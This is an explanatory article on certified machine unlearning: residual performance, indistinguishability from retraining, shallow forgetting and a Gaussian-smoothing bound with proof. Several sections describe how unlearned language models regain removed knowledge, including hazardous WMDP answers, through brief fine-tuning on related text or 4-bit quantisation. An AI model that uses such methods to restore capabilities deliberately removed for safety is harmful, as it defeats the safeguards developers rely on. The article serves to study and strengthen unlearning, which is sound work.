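# Certified machine unlearning under Gaussian weight perturbation: bounding how well a model can still perform on forgotten data

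## What unlearning promises, and what residual performance measures

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Deleting the data from a disk does not achieve this. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in response to all the examples at once. No single weight holds a given example, so nobody can simply delete that example from the model.

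Much of the pressure to make models unlearn data comes from the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) reports that regulators have begun to extend that right to models trained on the data. In draft guidance in 2020, the UK's data protection regulator warned that erasure might require retraining the model or deleting it. The concern also has a technical basis, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model.

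Retraining a model from scratch on the remaining data always satisfies a deletion request. But this takes a lot of computation for a large model, and it becomes impractical if requests arrive every week. Unlearning algorithms try to reach roughly the same result with less computation.

### One classifier, two requests

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including trucks, automobiles, airplanes and ships. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. ResNet-18 is an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights. Suppose someone trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and is then asked to make it forget either every truck or a random tenth of the training photographs.

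The photographs to remove are the *forget set*, and the ones that stay are the *retain set*. Training a fresh network on the retain set alone gives the *retrained model*, the standard against which researchers judge unlearning. *Residual performance* is the score that a model still gets on the forgotten data after unlearning. For a classifier the score is usually accuracy. With θ for the model's weights,

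A(θ) = (forgotten photographs that the model classifies correctly) ÷ (all forgotten photographs).

*SoK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to keep models from learning or remembering data, defines A more broadly, as any performance metric on any target dataset. So A(θ) can also be accuracy on new photographs of trucks, or a language model's exam score.

What should a model score once it has forgotten? That depends heavily on the request. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, retrained a ResNet-18 both ways. The network that never saw a truck classified 0% of the trucks correctly; it labelled 69% of them automobiles, 13% airplanes and 13% ships. The network that missed only a random tenth of the photographs got 97.42% of the forgotten trucks right. Over the whole forgotten tenth it scored 95.19%, against 94.67% on the test photographs. (Retraining also took three to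 four and a half times as much computation as the approximate methods they compared it with, and this is a tiny network by current standards.)

The score is high because nine tenths of the trucks were still in the training data, and a forgotten truck looks much like the others. For a network that never trained on it, a forgotten photograph is equivalent to a test photograph. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) reports the same pattern on harder datasets and includes the original model's score before unlearning. All three rows are for ResNet-18.

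| Photographs | Share forgotten | Original model, forget set | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 100.00% | 94.28% | 93.81% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10% | 99.99% | 75.59% | 74.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 1% | 99.96% | 58.52% | 59.54% |

The original models had nearly memorised the forget set. Retraining removes the part of the score that came from memorisation, about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 41 on Tiny-ImageNet. The rest remains because it comes from what the network learned about such pictures in general.

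### Removing influence and removing an ability

People want two different things from unlearning. Someone who invokes the right to erasure wants to remove the influence of certain data, such as photographs, so that the model is as it would have been had it never seen them. A developer worried about misuse wants a language model to lose the ability to help with something hazardous, whichever documents it learned that from. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) deals with removing data points. It distinguishes this from "concept unlearning", which aims to remove a topic such as Harry Potter, or harmful content, from a language model, usually without a formal guarantee.

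For the trucks, the two aims largely coincide, because retraining without the class removes both the influence of the photographs and the ability to name what is in them. For the random tenth, retraining removes only the influence. The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet it still scores about 94% there. Pushing that score down to 60% would not make the forgetting more thorough, and the model's unusually poor performance on those photographs would itself point to them.

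Mirlach and colleagues raise this objection to the many unlearning methods that work by making a model worse on the forget set. To check for influence, they use a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. They report how often the attack ranks a random forgotten photograph above a random one that was never used for training, so 50% is chance. When the forget set was a tenth of CIFAR-10, the attack reached 59.50% against the original model and 50.19% against the retrained one.

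The most telling case is Bad Teacher, a method that trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set. When the forget set was 1% of CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher brought accuracy on it to 73.93%, 1.25 points below the retrained model's 75.18%. Judged by residual performance, this is nearly perfect unlearning. But the membership attack scored 29.79%, far below chance. The forgotten photographs could still be distinguished, because an attacker who noticed this could reverse every guess and rank about 70% of the pairs correctly.

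Residual performance measures a model's ability on the forgotten data. An upper bound on it is therefore useful to a developer who wants to remove a capability, but it does little to help someone who wants a photograph's influence on the model erased.

Residual performance is a shallow measure even of ability. The retrained network scores 0% on trucks partly because it never saw the label "truck". It classified most of them as automobiles, so it clearly encodes a good deal about what they look like. Khalil and colleagues applied six approximate methods to the truck request, including plain further training on the retain set. All six reached 0%, so the score cannot show which of them forgot more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is judging a model by its current score, because a small change to the weights may restore the lost performance.

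### Indistinguishable from retraining

For the removal of influence there is a precise definition. Training is random: the starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the network sees the examples. Retraining therefore yields a probability distribution over weight vectors, and so does an unlearning algorithm. Let θᵣ be the random outcome of retraining on the retain set, and θᵤ the random outcome of training on everything and then unlearning. The two procedures are *(ε, ζ)-indistinguishable* if, for every set S of possible weight vectors,

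Pr[θᵤ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θᵣ ∈ S] + ζ

and

Pr[θᵣ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θᵤ ∈ S] + ζ.

Most papers write δ where Zhang and colleagues write ζ.

The set S can encode any yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether its fifth weight is positive or whether it scores above 97% on the forget set. Under the first inequality, a "yes" can't be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The factor e^ε limits the ratio, and ζ is a small extra allowance. For example, if ε = 0.1, ζ = 0.00001 and retraining produces a "yes" 2% of the time, unlearning can produce one at most about 2.2% of the time. The second inequality covers the reverse case, where retraining often produces a kind of model that unlearning rarely does, since the absence of such models would also help distinguish unlearning from retraining. When ε and ζ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which researchers call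 exact unlearning.

The definition does not require a low score on the forgotten data. If S is the set of weight vectors with A(θ) above some level, the inequalities bound the unlearned model's probability of exceeding that level in terms of the retrained model's probability. For the random tenth of CIFAR-10, a model that is unlearned perfectly still scores about 94% on the forgotten images.

*Certified unlearning* is unlearning with a proof of (ε, ζ)-indistinguishability from retraining. It grew out of differential privacy, which requires that the distribution of a training algorithm's output barely change when one record in the data changes. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) used its inequality to compare a model after a record is removed with a model that never had the record.

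Unlearning is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. A differentially private model satisfies it without a removal step, because no single record had much influence on the model, but such models are usually less accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and compares new inputs with them, is not differentially private, but deleting a stored example removes its influence completely.

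Papers differ slightly in what they compare the unlearned model with. Koloskova and colleagues accept any reference procedure that has no access to the forget set. They mostly run their own unlearning algorithm on a retrained model, so that it goes through the same further processing as the unlearned one.

### Noise that hides and noise that probes

An unlearned model's weights can be very close to the retrained weights and still reveal that the forgotten data was used in training. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy example. Suppose a linear model is trained on data in which example i has a 1 in position i, zeros everywhere else, and the target value i. If the weights start at zero, or training penalises large ones, weight i ends up nonzero only if example i was in the data. Suppose an unlearning algorithm then shrinks weight 5 from nearly 5 to 0.001. The result is extremely close to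 the retrained model, where that weight is exactly 0, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can still tell that example 5 was in the data.

Adding a random error much larger than 0.001 to every weight hides the leftover. The algorithm in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first estimates the retrained weights, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to a bound on the estimate's error. This is the *unlearning noise*, and s is its standard deviation per weight. The noise stays in the model that the user receives and reduces its accuracy somewhat.

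*Smoothing noise* is also Gaussian but serves a different purpose. An analyst makes many copies of a finished model, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, measures each copy's residual performance, and then discards the copies. The delivered model does not change, and its training data is no better hidden. The procedure shows how well models with nearby weights perform on the forgotten data, whereas an ordinary evaluation scores only the delivered model.

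Unlearning noise and smoothing noise are easy to confuse because papers on certified unlearning, including the last two named here, tend to write σ for unlearning noise. A model may well contain unlearning noise already when smoothing noise is added to analyze it. The bounds on residual performance in the following sections come from smoothing noise.

### Distance, Φ and quantiles

To say how near one model is to another, the theory uses the Euclidean distance between their weight vectors, ordinary straight-line distance extended to d weights:

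‖θ − θ′‖₂ = √[(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + … + (θ_d − θ′_d)²].

Small changes to each weight can add up to a large distance when a network has many weights, which intuition from three dimensions can miss. In a network with 11 million weights, a move of length 1 could change a single weight by 1 or every weight by only 0.0003. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per weight has a length close to σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With σ = 0.01, that length is about 33, so noise that looks negligible in each weight moves the model about 33 times as far as a move of length 1.

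Φ(z) is the probability that a random number drawn from the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into z, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 because about nine in ten draws fall below 1.28. Together, the two functions show how adding 1 to z changes a probability. A probability of 0.5 becomes Φ(0 + 1) ≈ 0.84, and a probability of 0.9 becomes Φ(1.28 + 1) ≈ 0.989.

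A function of one variable is enough even for 11 million weights. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every weight is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ along any direction. If the centre of the noise moves by a distance η, only the ratio η/σ matters, which is the number of standard deviations it moved.

For a fraction q, the q-quantile of a random score is the smallest value t such that the score is at most t with probability at least q. Suppose ten noisy copies of an unlearned model classify 3, 5, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 20, 34 and 71 per cent of the forgotten trucks correctly. Their average is 17.8%. Their 0.5-quantile is 9%, and their 0.9-quantile is 34% because nine of the ten copies score 34% or less. The 0.9-quantile would still be 34% if the highest-scoring copy had scored 100% instead of 71%.

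## Forgetting that a small change of weights undoes

The last layer of the ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 adds a constant to the score for "truck". If someone lowers this one number far enough, the network never answers "truck". Its residual performance on trucks is then 0%, the same as that of the network retrained without them. But the other 11 million weights still contain everything the network learned about trucks, so raising the constant again restores the original classifier.

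This is an extreme case of *shallow forgetting*: residual performance is low at the delivered weights and high at weights close by. If v is a change to the delivered weights θ, the best score within distance r is

M(r) = max A(θ + v), over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ r.

An ordinary evaluation measures M(0), which equals A(θ). Forgetting is shallow if M(0) is low but M(r) is high for some small r. Testing on more photographs can't reveal this, because it only makes the estimate of A(θ) more precise, and the value of A at one point doesn't limit its value at another. Khalil and colleagues brought six methods to 0% on trucks, but the resulting models may differ widely in M(r).

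Nobody can compute M(r) exactly for a real network because there are far too many directions to try. *Recovery fine-tuning* searches for a good direction by briefly training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten data while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. The score it reaches is a lower bound on M(r), so if it fails, a better search might still succeed.

### Recovery in an image classifier

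Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their review also deals with data that owners have altered to resist learning, by adding faint patterns that leave a model poor at recognising clean photographs, and they combined the two subjects in one experiment. They altered the first four classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats) and left the other six clean. Then they made the network forget one whole class at a time, with three methods:

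- Influence functions estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, and shift them by that amount.
- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model's error there grows.
- Fine-tuning simply continues training on the retain set and lets the forgotten class fade.

The scores below are for forgetting dogs, a clean class, at the gentler of two settings for each method. The right-hand column gives accuracy on ships and trucks, which the network was supposed to keep.

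| Network | Test photographs of dogs | Ships and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.80% | 97.55% |
| Influence functions | 0% | 78.50% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 90.25% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.40% | 96.45% |
| Retrained without dogs | 0% | 96.85% |

Fine-tuning was the least thorough method by residual performance, but its forgetting was harder to undo than that of influence functions or gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tried to restore each network's accuracy using a tenth of the clean training photographs of the forgotten class, letting the weights move by a distance of up to 0.4 or 0.8. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, a distance of 0.4 changes each one by about 0.0001. After influence functions or gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten class rose nearly to its level before unlearning. After fine-tuning, it stayed close to the retrained network's accuracy at 0.4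 and was lower than the retrained network's at 0.8. The pattern held for the other classes they tried.

Their explanation is that gradient ascent and influence functions push the weights in a "negative" direction, which a little ordinary training on the same class reverses. Fine-tuning takes more steps and uses more of the retained data, so the network reuses capacity for other classes and forgets the old one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by giving gradient ascent an equal number of steps on retained data.

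The altered data limits how far these results generalise. With one type of alteration, the network recognised only 9.9% of clean test airplanes before any unlearning. When recovery then brings its accuracy on airplanes close to that of a network trained on clean ones, it has partly added an ability the network had never shown. The clean classes are a better test, and the methods ranked similarly on them. But every network had learned four of its ten classes from altered photographs, and a network trained entirely on clean data might behave differently.

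### Why the retrained model is the right comparison

Any network can learn to recognise dogs by training on images of them, so a high score after recovery fine-tuning does not by itself show that the unlearned model retained anything. The baseline is the retrained model, which never saw the forget set, so whatever it gains from the same fine-tuning is new learning. Only a larger gain in the unlearned model suggests that something was left over.

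Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested models on clean data by counting how many passes of fine-tuning each needed before its loss on the forget set came within 5% of the original model's. They put no limit on how far the weights could move. When the forget set was a whole class of CIFAR-10, the retrained network needed about 13 passes on average. One method retrains only the last layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones alone. It matched the retrained network's 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and, across the paper's accuracy and membership tests, came closest to retraining of all the methods, yet it relearned the class in fewer than 3 passes. The early layers evidently still held features that made the class easy to relearn.

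On a smaller dataset of five classes, the retrained network itself needed just one pass to relearn the class. It had started from a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, so the class wasn't really new to it. Relearning in one pass is therefore no sign of shallow forgetting on this dataset, although it would strongly suggest shallow forgetting on the full one.

A model can also relearn too slowly. When the forget set was half of one class, the retrained network took about 17 passes to relearn it, while networks from two unlearning methods had not done so within 30. This suits a developer who wants to remove an ability, but for someone who wants a photograph's influence erased, it is another discrepancy from the retrained network, much like a membership score far below chance. The same applies to the fine-tuned networks of Zhang and colleagues that recovered less than the retrained one.

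The baseline matters again in their experiment on Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They trained it to judge sentiment and toxicity on text they had altered to resist learning, then tried to make it forget three of the tasks. Besides fine-tuning and gradient ascent, they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forgotten answers as examples of what not to write. On the third task, the model scored 76.08% before unlearning and a retrained model scored 66.07%, so unlearning should have lowered the score by about ten points. All three methods raised it instead, to between 79.58% and 80.68%. On the second task, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, 88.00% against 87.60%, so judged by accuracy there was nothing to forget. Only the first task looked forgotten, and modest changes to the weights brought it back. Fine-tuning had been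 reliable on whole classes of photographs but had no clear advantage here. The depth of forgetting seems to depend on the task as much as on the method.

### Language models that remember from a hint

Other experiments on language models avoid the altered data. The most striking ones recover forgotten content with text that doesn't contain it.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92, and three unlearning methods lowered this to between 1.00 and 1.67. Hu and colleagues then briefly trained the unlearned models on general public information about related subjects, after making sure it answered none of the test questions. The averages rose to between 5.08 and 5.20.

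This design deals with the baseline problem differently. If the answers cannot be learned from the new text, they must have come from the model. In one case, which involved no hazardous material, they trained a model on text about Harry Potter, made it unlearn that text, and then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining.

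Hu and colleagues suggest that this works because unlearning makes each forgotten word less likely but leaves the associations between words in place. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on fragments that ended in "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". The model produced the pair again in 100% of trials when the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. Recovery therefore depended on how strongly the model had originally associated the two names.

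Studies disagree somewhat about what makes a hint effective. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked much better than unrelated text. In the names experiment, gibberish brought back the pair 9% of the time, and a list of women's names did so 20% of the time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds only a limited role for shared topic and attributes more of the effect to shared sentence structure. If that is right, text on a harmless and quite different subject could undo unlearning if its sentences are structured like those in the forgotten text, and screening later training data for sensitive topics would not prevent this.

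Either way, the evidence concerns a small amount of data, not the small distance in weights that defines shallow forgetting. Hu and colleagues did not limit how far the weights could move, so their results show that the unlearned models still held the forgotten content, but not that a model with high residual performance lay within any particular distance r.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can undo unlearning. It requires no training or data, and companies do it routinely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that try to preserve a model's general usefulness while it forgets news articles or the Harry Potter books. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After rounding to 4 bits per weight,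 they had 83% of it. In one case the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

The cause is arithmetic. Rounding to N bits replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with step size Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.234 to 0.226, both values round to 0.2, which erases the change. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to different numbers and part of the change remains. If weights fall evenly within their steps, a change of size u, smaller than the step Δ, crosses a rounding boundary with probability u/Δ. A change of a twentieth of a step therefore leaves 95% of the weights at the same rounded value. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly argues that when updates are smaller than half a step, many weights of the unlearned and original models share a value after rounding, making the two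 rounded models nearly identical.

Developers deliberately keep unlearning updates this small because large training steps damage the model's other abilities. According to the 2024 study, common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates, which set the size of each training step, of 0.00001 or less, while the original training of such models typically used 0.0001 or more.

In terms of distance, rounding is not a small change. In the example it moved the unlearned weight by 0.026, over three times as far as unlearning had. But it reveals something about small changes, namely that the original model is very near. If unlearning moved the weights by a total distance D, then the original model lies at distance D from the delivered one, and

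M(r) ≥ A(original model) for every r ≥ D.

No unlearning method can forget deeply within a radius larger than the distance it has moved the weights. Moving the weights a long way doesn't guarantee deep forgetting, though, because a method could change weights that have no bearing on trucks and leave a good truck classifier close by.

### Moving further, and to flatter ground

An obvious remedy is to move the weights further, and Hu and colleagues found some support for it. Their attack recovered forgotten keywords more than 70% of the time when unlearning had only just begun to work, and less often as unlearning moved the model further from the original. Models were also especially easy to restore when unlearning had adjusted only a small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate so that the changes would survive rounding. Because the larger steps hurt performance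 on other tasks, the researchers updated only the parts of the model that mattered most for the forgotten content. This helped, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the exact settings.

Another approach is to look for weights whose whole neighbourhood performs badly on the forget set. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, first showed the weakness: one pass of training on as few as 20 forgotten examples brought harmful answers back in a model unlearned with NPO. They then built the attack into the unlearning. Let ℓ_f be a loss that is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and ℓ_r the ordinary loss on the retain set. Instead of minimising their weighted sum at θ alone, they minimise

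max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ), plus λ · ℓ_r(θ),

where λ sets how much the retained data counts. The first term plays the part of M(r), with a loss in place of a score: it is the forget loss at the worst point within distance ρ. Finding that point exactly is as hopeless as before, so they approximate the loss near θ by a straight slope. The worst direction is then straight up the slope, and the first term becomes roughly

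ℓ_f(θ) + ρ · ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂,

where ∇ℓ_f is the slope. So the method looks for weights where forgetting is good and the surface around them is flat. Its name is sharpness-aware minimisation, and researchers had developed it for a different purpose, to make models do better on new data. On two language-model benchmarks it consistently made relearning harder, as did related techniques. One of those is to average the loss over Gaussian perturbations of the weights during training, a close relative of smoothing noise. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the flatness idea to models that handle both images and text, to stop them describing things that aren't in a picture.

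Flatness makes recovery harder but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. The slope at θ describes the surface only very close to θ, and a relearning attack can go further than ρ. The evidence for the remedy also comes from particular attacks, which only bound M(r) from below. Zhang and colleagues' certificate gives an upper bound, but only for random draws of weights near the model, not for the best weights an attacker could find.

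### Changing the photograph instead of the weights

All of these experiments alter the model. Hsu and colleagues leave the weights alone and alter the forgotten photographs. They add a little random noise to each one and ask whether the unlearned network still recognises it more often than the retrained network does. For a photograph x with correct label y, they define *residual knowledge* as

Pr[unlearned network labels x′ as y] ÷ Pr[retrained network labels x′ as y],

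where x′ is a noisy copy of x. They estimate both probabilities from 100 noisy copies. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned network has the advantage.

A method based on a linear approximation of the network unlearned 100 airplane photographs from a small dataset of five CIFAR classes. Without noise, none of the 100 had a ratio above 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.013, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, 11% did. On full CIFAR-10, 2,000 airplane photographs were unlearned by noisy gradient descent, which continues training on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise to each step. With pixel noise of 0.013, 8.5% of them had a ratio above 1. When the pixel noise was increased to 0.031, the share rose to 48% in the small dataset but fell to about 7% in the large one.

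A photograph counts towards these percentages whether the unlearned network recognises one more noisy copy of it than the retrained network or fifty more, so they don't measure the size of the advantage. Two networks retrained from different random starting points would also differ, with each recognising more noisy copies of some photographs than the other. Computing the same percentage for a second retrained network would help separate leftover knowledge from this ordinary variation.

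Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement on perturbed inputs is unavoidable, even when unlearning satisfies (ε, ζ)-indistinguishability with nonzero ε and ζ. Their proof places all inputs on a high-dimensional sphere and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of it. This is a strong assumption for networks that classify ordinary photographs almost identically, although the sphere also includes unrecognizable inputs, on which they may disagree more.

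A model with low accuracy on the original forgotten photographs at nearby weights may still classify noisy copies of them correctly. A(θ) can use any dataset, so an evaluator concerned about both kinds of change can add the noisy copies to the test set and then perturb the weights.

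## The smoothed quantile and the theorem that bounds it

Recovery fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on M(r), the best score within distance r of the delivered weights. An upper bound is possible for a weaker quantity. Suppose someone moves the weights a limited distance in any direction and then adds Gaussian noise. A theorem originally about noisy photographs limits how well the resulting network can do on the forgotten data, leaving aside a small share of the noise draws. Applying the theorem requires measurements only around the delivered weights.

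### The quantile of a noisy model

Let κ be the smoothing noise, or κ ~ N(0, σ²I) in the usual shorthand. A copy of the model with weights θ + κ has a random score A(θ + κ), and the *smoothed quantile* is the q-quantile of that score:

h_q(θ) = inf{t : Pr[A(θ + κ) ≤ t] ≥ q},

where "inf" picks out the smallest t that meets the condition. The probability covers every possible draw of the noise, so an analyst can only estimate it from a finite number of copies and has to allow for sampling error. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, introduced this quantity for the accuracy of networks trained on altered photographs.

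The network with the lowered "truck" constant shows why q should be high. Raising the constant past some threshold restores, say, 97% accuracy on trucks. For simplicity, suppose noise in the other 11 million weights has no effect and the constant lies 2.29σ below the threshold. Noise then lifts it over the threshold in about 1.1% of copies. Those copies score 97% and the rest score 0%.

The mean score is about 1%, the same as for a network whose noisy copies all score about 1% and which has no good truck classifier nearby. The median is 0%, so it doesn't reveal the problem either, but the 0.995-quantile is 97%. A quantile with q close to 1 is therefore closer to the worst case than the mean or median.

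Setting q to exactly 1 would not be useful, because for a network like ResNet-18, h₁(θ) would be close to 100% however well the model had forgotten. Gaussian noise has a tiny but nonzero chance of moving the weights close to any value, including values that make an excellent truck classifier.

### The theorem

Now let the centre of the noise move from θ to θ + v. The *shift radius* η is the greatest length that v may have. For every v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ η,

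h_q(θ + v) ≤ h_q̄(θ), where q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ).

The theorem bounds the q-quantile at each of infinitely many unexamined centres by a single number, a somewhat higher quantile at the delivered weights.

For q = 0.9 and η = σ, we get q̄ = Φ(1.28 + 1) ≈ 0.989. If 98.9% of the noisy copies of the delivered model score 15% or less, then so do at least 90% of the noisy copies of any model whose weights are within distance σ of the delivered model's. Equivalently, a single network drawn with weights θ + v + κ scores at most h_q̄(θ) with probability at least q.

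The level q̄ rises quickly with the radius. For q = 0.9:

| Shift radius η | Level q̄ | Largest share of noisy copies that may score above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5σ | 0.963 | about 1 in 27 |
| σ | 0.989 | about 1 in 89 |
| 2σ | 0.9995 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 3σ | 0.99999 | about 1 in 108,000 |

A bound that covers shifts of 3σ depends on how the best few copies in several hundred thousand perform, and few developers could evaluate that many networks.

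There is a similar theorem for the mean. For a score between 0 and 1 with mean g(θ) under the noise,

g(θ + v) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(θ)) + η/σ).

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argues that quantiles usually give tighter limits, because the bound on the mean makes little use of how the scores are spread. Suppose 99.9% of the noisy copies score between 9% and 11%, with a mean of 10%. For η = σ, the bound on the mean is 39%, because the formula must also hold when one copy in ten scores 100% and the rest score 0%, which gives the same mean. For the same η, the bound on the 0.9-quantile is at most 11%.

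### The proof

Write T for the right-hand side, h_q̄(θ), and let G be the set of all weight vectors w with A(w) ≤ T. By the definition of the quantile, a noisy copy of the delivered model falls in G with probability at least q̄:

Pr[θ + κ ∈ G] ≥ q̄.

(Wang and colleagues write an equals sign at this point. With 5,000 forgotten trucks the score has only 5,001 possible values, so the probability of scoring at most T may jump past q̄ without ever equalling it. The proof works with the inequality.)

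The theorem follows if a noisy copy of the shifted model falls in G with probability at least q. The proof must therefore bound how much probability G can lose when the centre moves by v. G could have any shape, so the bound must hold for the least favourable one.

To find that shape, compare the two noise distributions at each point. The density of the noise around θ + v, divided by its density around θ, is

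R(w) = exp( v·(w − θ)/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

The dot product v·(w − θ) grows with the distance from θ to w in the direction of the shift, and R depends on w in no other way. Points far back, against the direction of v, have low ratios and lose most of their probability when the centre moves. Points far forward gain. The least favourable set therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These form a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to v:

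H = {w : v·(w − θ) ≤ σ‖v‖₂ · Φ⁻¹(q̄)}.

With the boundary in this position, H has probability exactly q̄ before the shift.

This is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in 1933 while looking for the best rule to decide which of two distributions a sample came from, given a limit on false alarms. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied it to Gaussian noise with the following argument. Let P be probability before the shift, Q probability after it, and c the value of R on the boundary of H. Write G∖H for the part of G outside H, and H∖G for the part of H outside G.

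1. P(G) is at least q̄, and P(H) equals q̄. Taking away the part that the two sets share leaves P(G∖H) ≥ P(H∖G).
2. Outside H the ratio exceeds c, so Q(G∖H) ≥ c · P(G∖H).
3. Inside H the ratio is at most c, so Q(H∖G) ≤ c · P(H∖G).
4. Therefore Q(G) − Q(H) = Q(G∖H) − Q(H∖G) ≥ c · [P(G∖H) − P(H∖G)] ≥ 0.

So after the shift G has at least as much probability as H, and it remains to compute Q(H). This takes only one dimension, because the noise along v is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Before the shift, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(q̄) standard deviations in front of the centre. The shift carries the centre ‖v‖₂/σ standard deviations towards it:

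Q(H) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̄) − ‖v‖₂/σ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̄) − η/σ) = q.

The inequality holds because ‖v‖₂ ≤ η, and the last step rearranges the definition of q̄. When q = 0.9 and η = σ, the longest permitted shift reduces the half-space's probability from 98.9% to 90%.

A noisy copy of the shifted model thus scores at most T with probability at least q, so T meets the condition in the definition of h_q(θ + v). Since h_q(θ + v) is the smallest value that meets this condition, h_q(θ + v) ≤ T, which proves the theorem.

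Chiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues take a shorter route, citing a lemma from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). By this lemma, if we average any function with values between 0 and 1 over the noise and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average, the result changes by at most ‖v‖₂/σ when the centre moves by v. The average of the function that equals 1 on G and 0 elsewhere is the probability of G, so the lemma gives the loss directly. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derives the same lemma from the Neyman–Pearson argument of Cohen and colleagues, so both routes use the same fact about Gaussians.

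### A network that attains the worst case

The truck network is close to the half-space case. Under the simplifying assumption about the other weights, its low-scoring weight vectors are exactly those with the "truck" constant below the threshold, and these vectors form a half-space.

The delivered constant lies 2.29σ below the threshold, so 98.9% of noisy copies score 0%. If the constant rises by σ, it is still 1.29σ below the threshold. Slightly more than 90% of noisy copies score 0%, so the 0.9-quantile is still 0%, as the theorem requires. If the constant rises by 1.01σ, the share scoring 0% drops just below 90%, and the 0.9-quantile jumps from 0% to 97%.

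No proof could certify a noticeably larger radius from the same information. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers. Beyond their radius, some classifier always fits everything the analyst has measured but changes its answer. For most real networks the low-scoring weights won't form a half-space, and the true quantile may rise more slowly than the theorem allows, but an analyst who knows only the share of low-scoring copies can't use this to certify a larger radius.

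### What the theorem does and does not assume

The proof uses the shape of the Gaussian and almost nothing about the network. A enters only through the set G, which can consist of any number of separate pieces. The loss does not have to be convex (bowl-shaped), a condition that some certified unlearning methods impose and that neural networks don't meet. The score does not have to be smooth either, so it can be accuracy, which stays constant as the weights change and then jumps when the predicted label of one photograph flips. The proof also doesn't depend on the architecture or the number of weights.

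The theorem allows the score to be random for fixed weights, because Cohen and colleagues also prove their lemma for random functions. This matters for language models, which usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same model can get different scores on the same exam.

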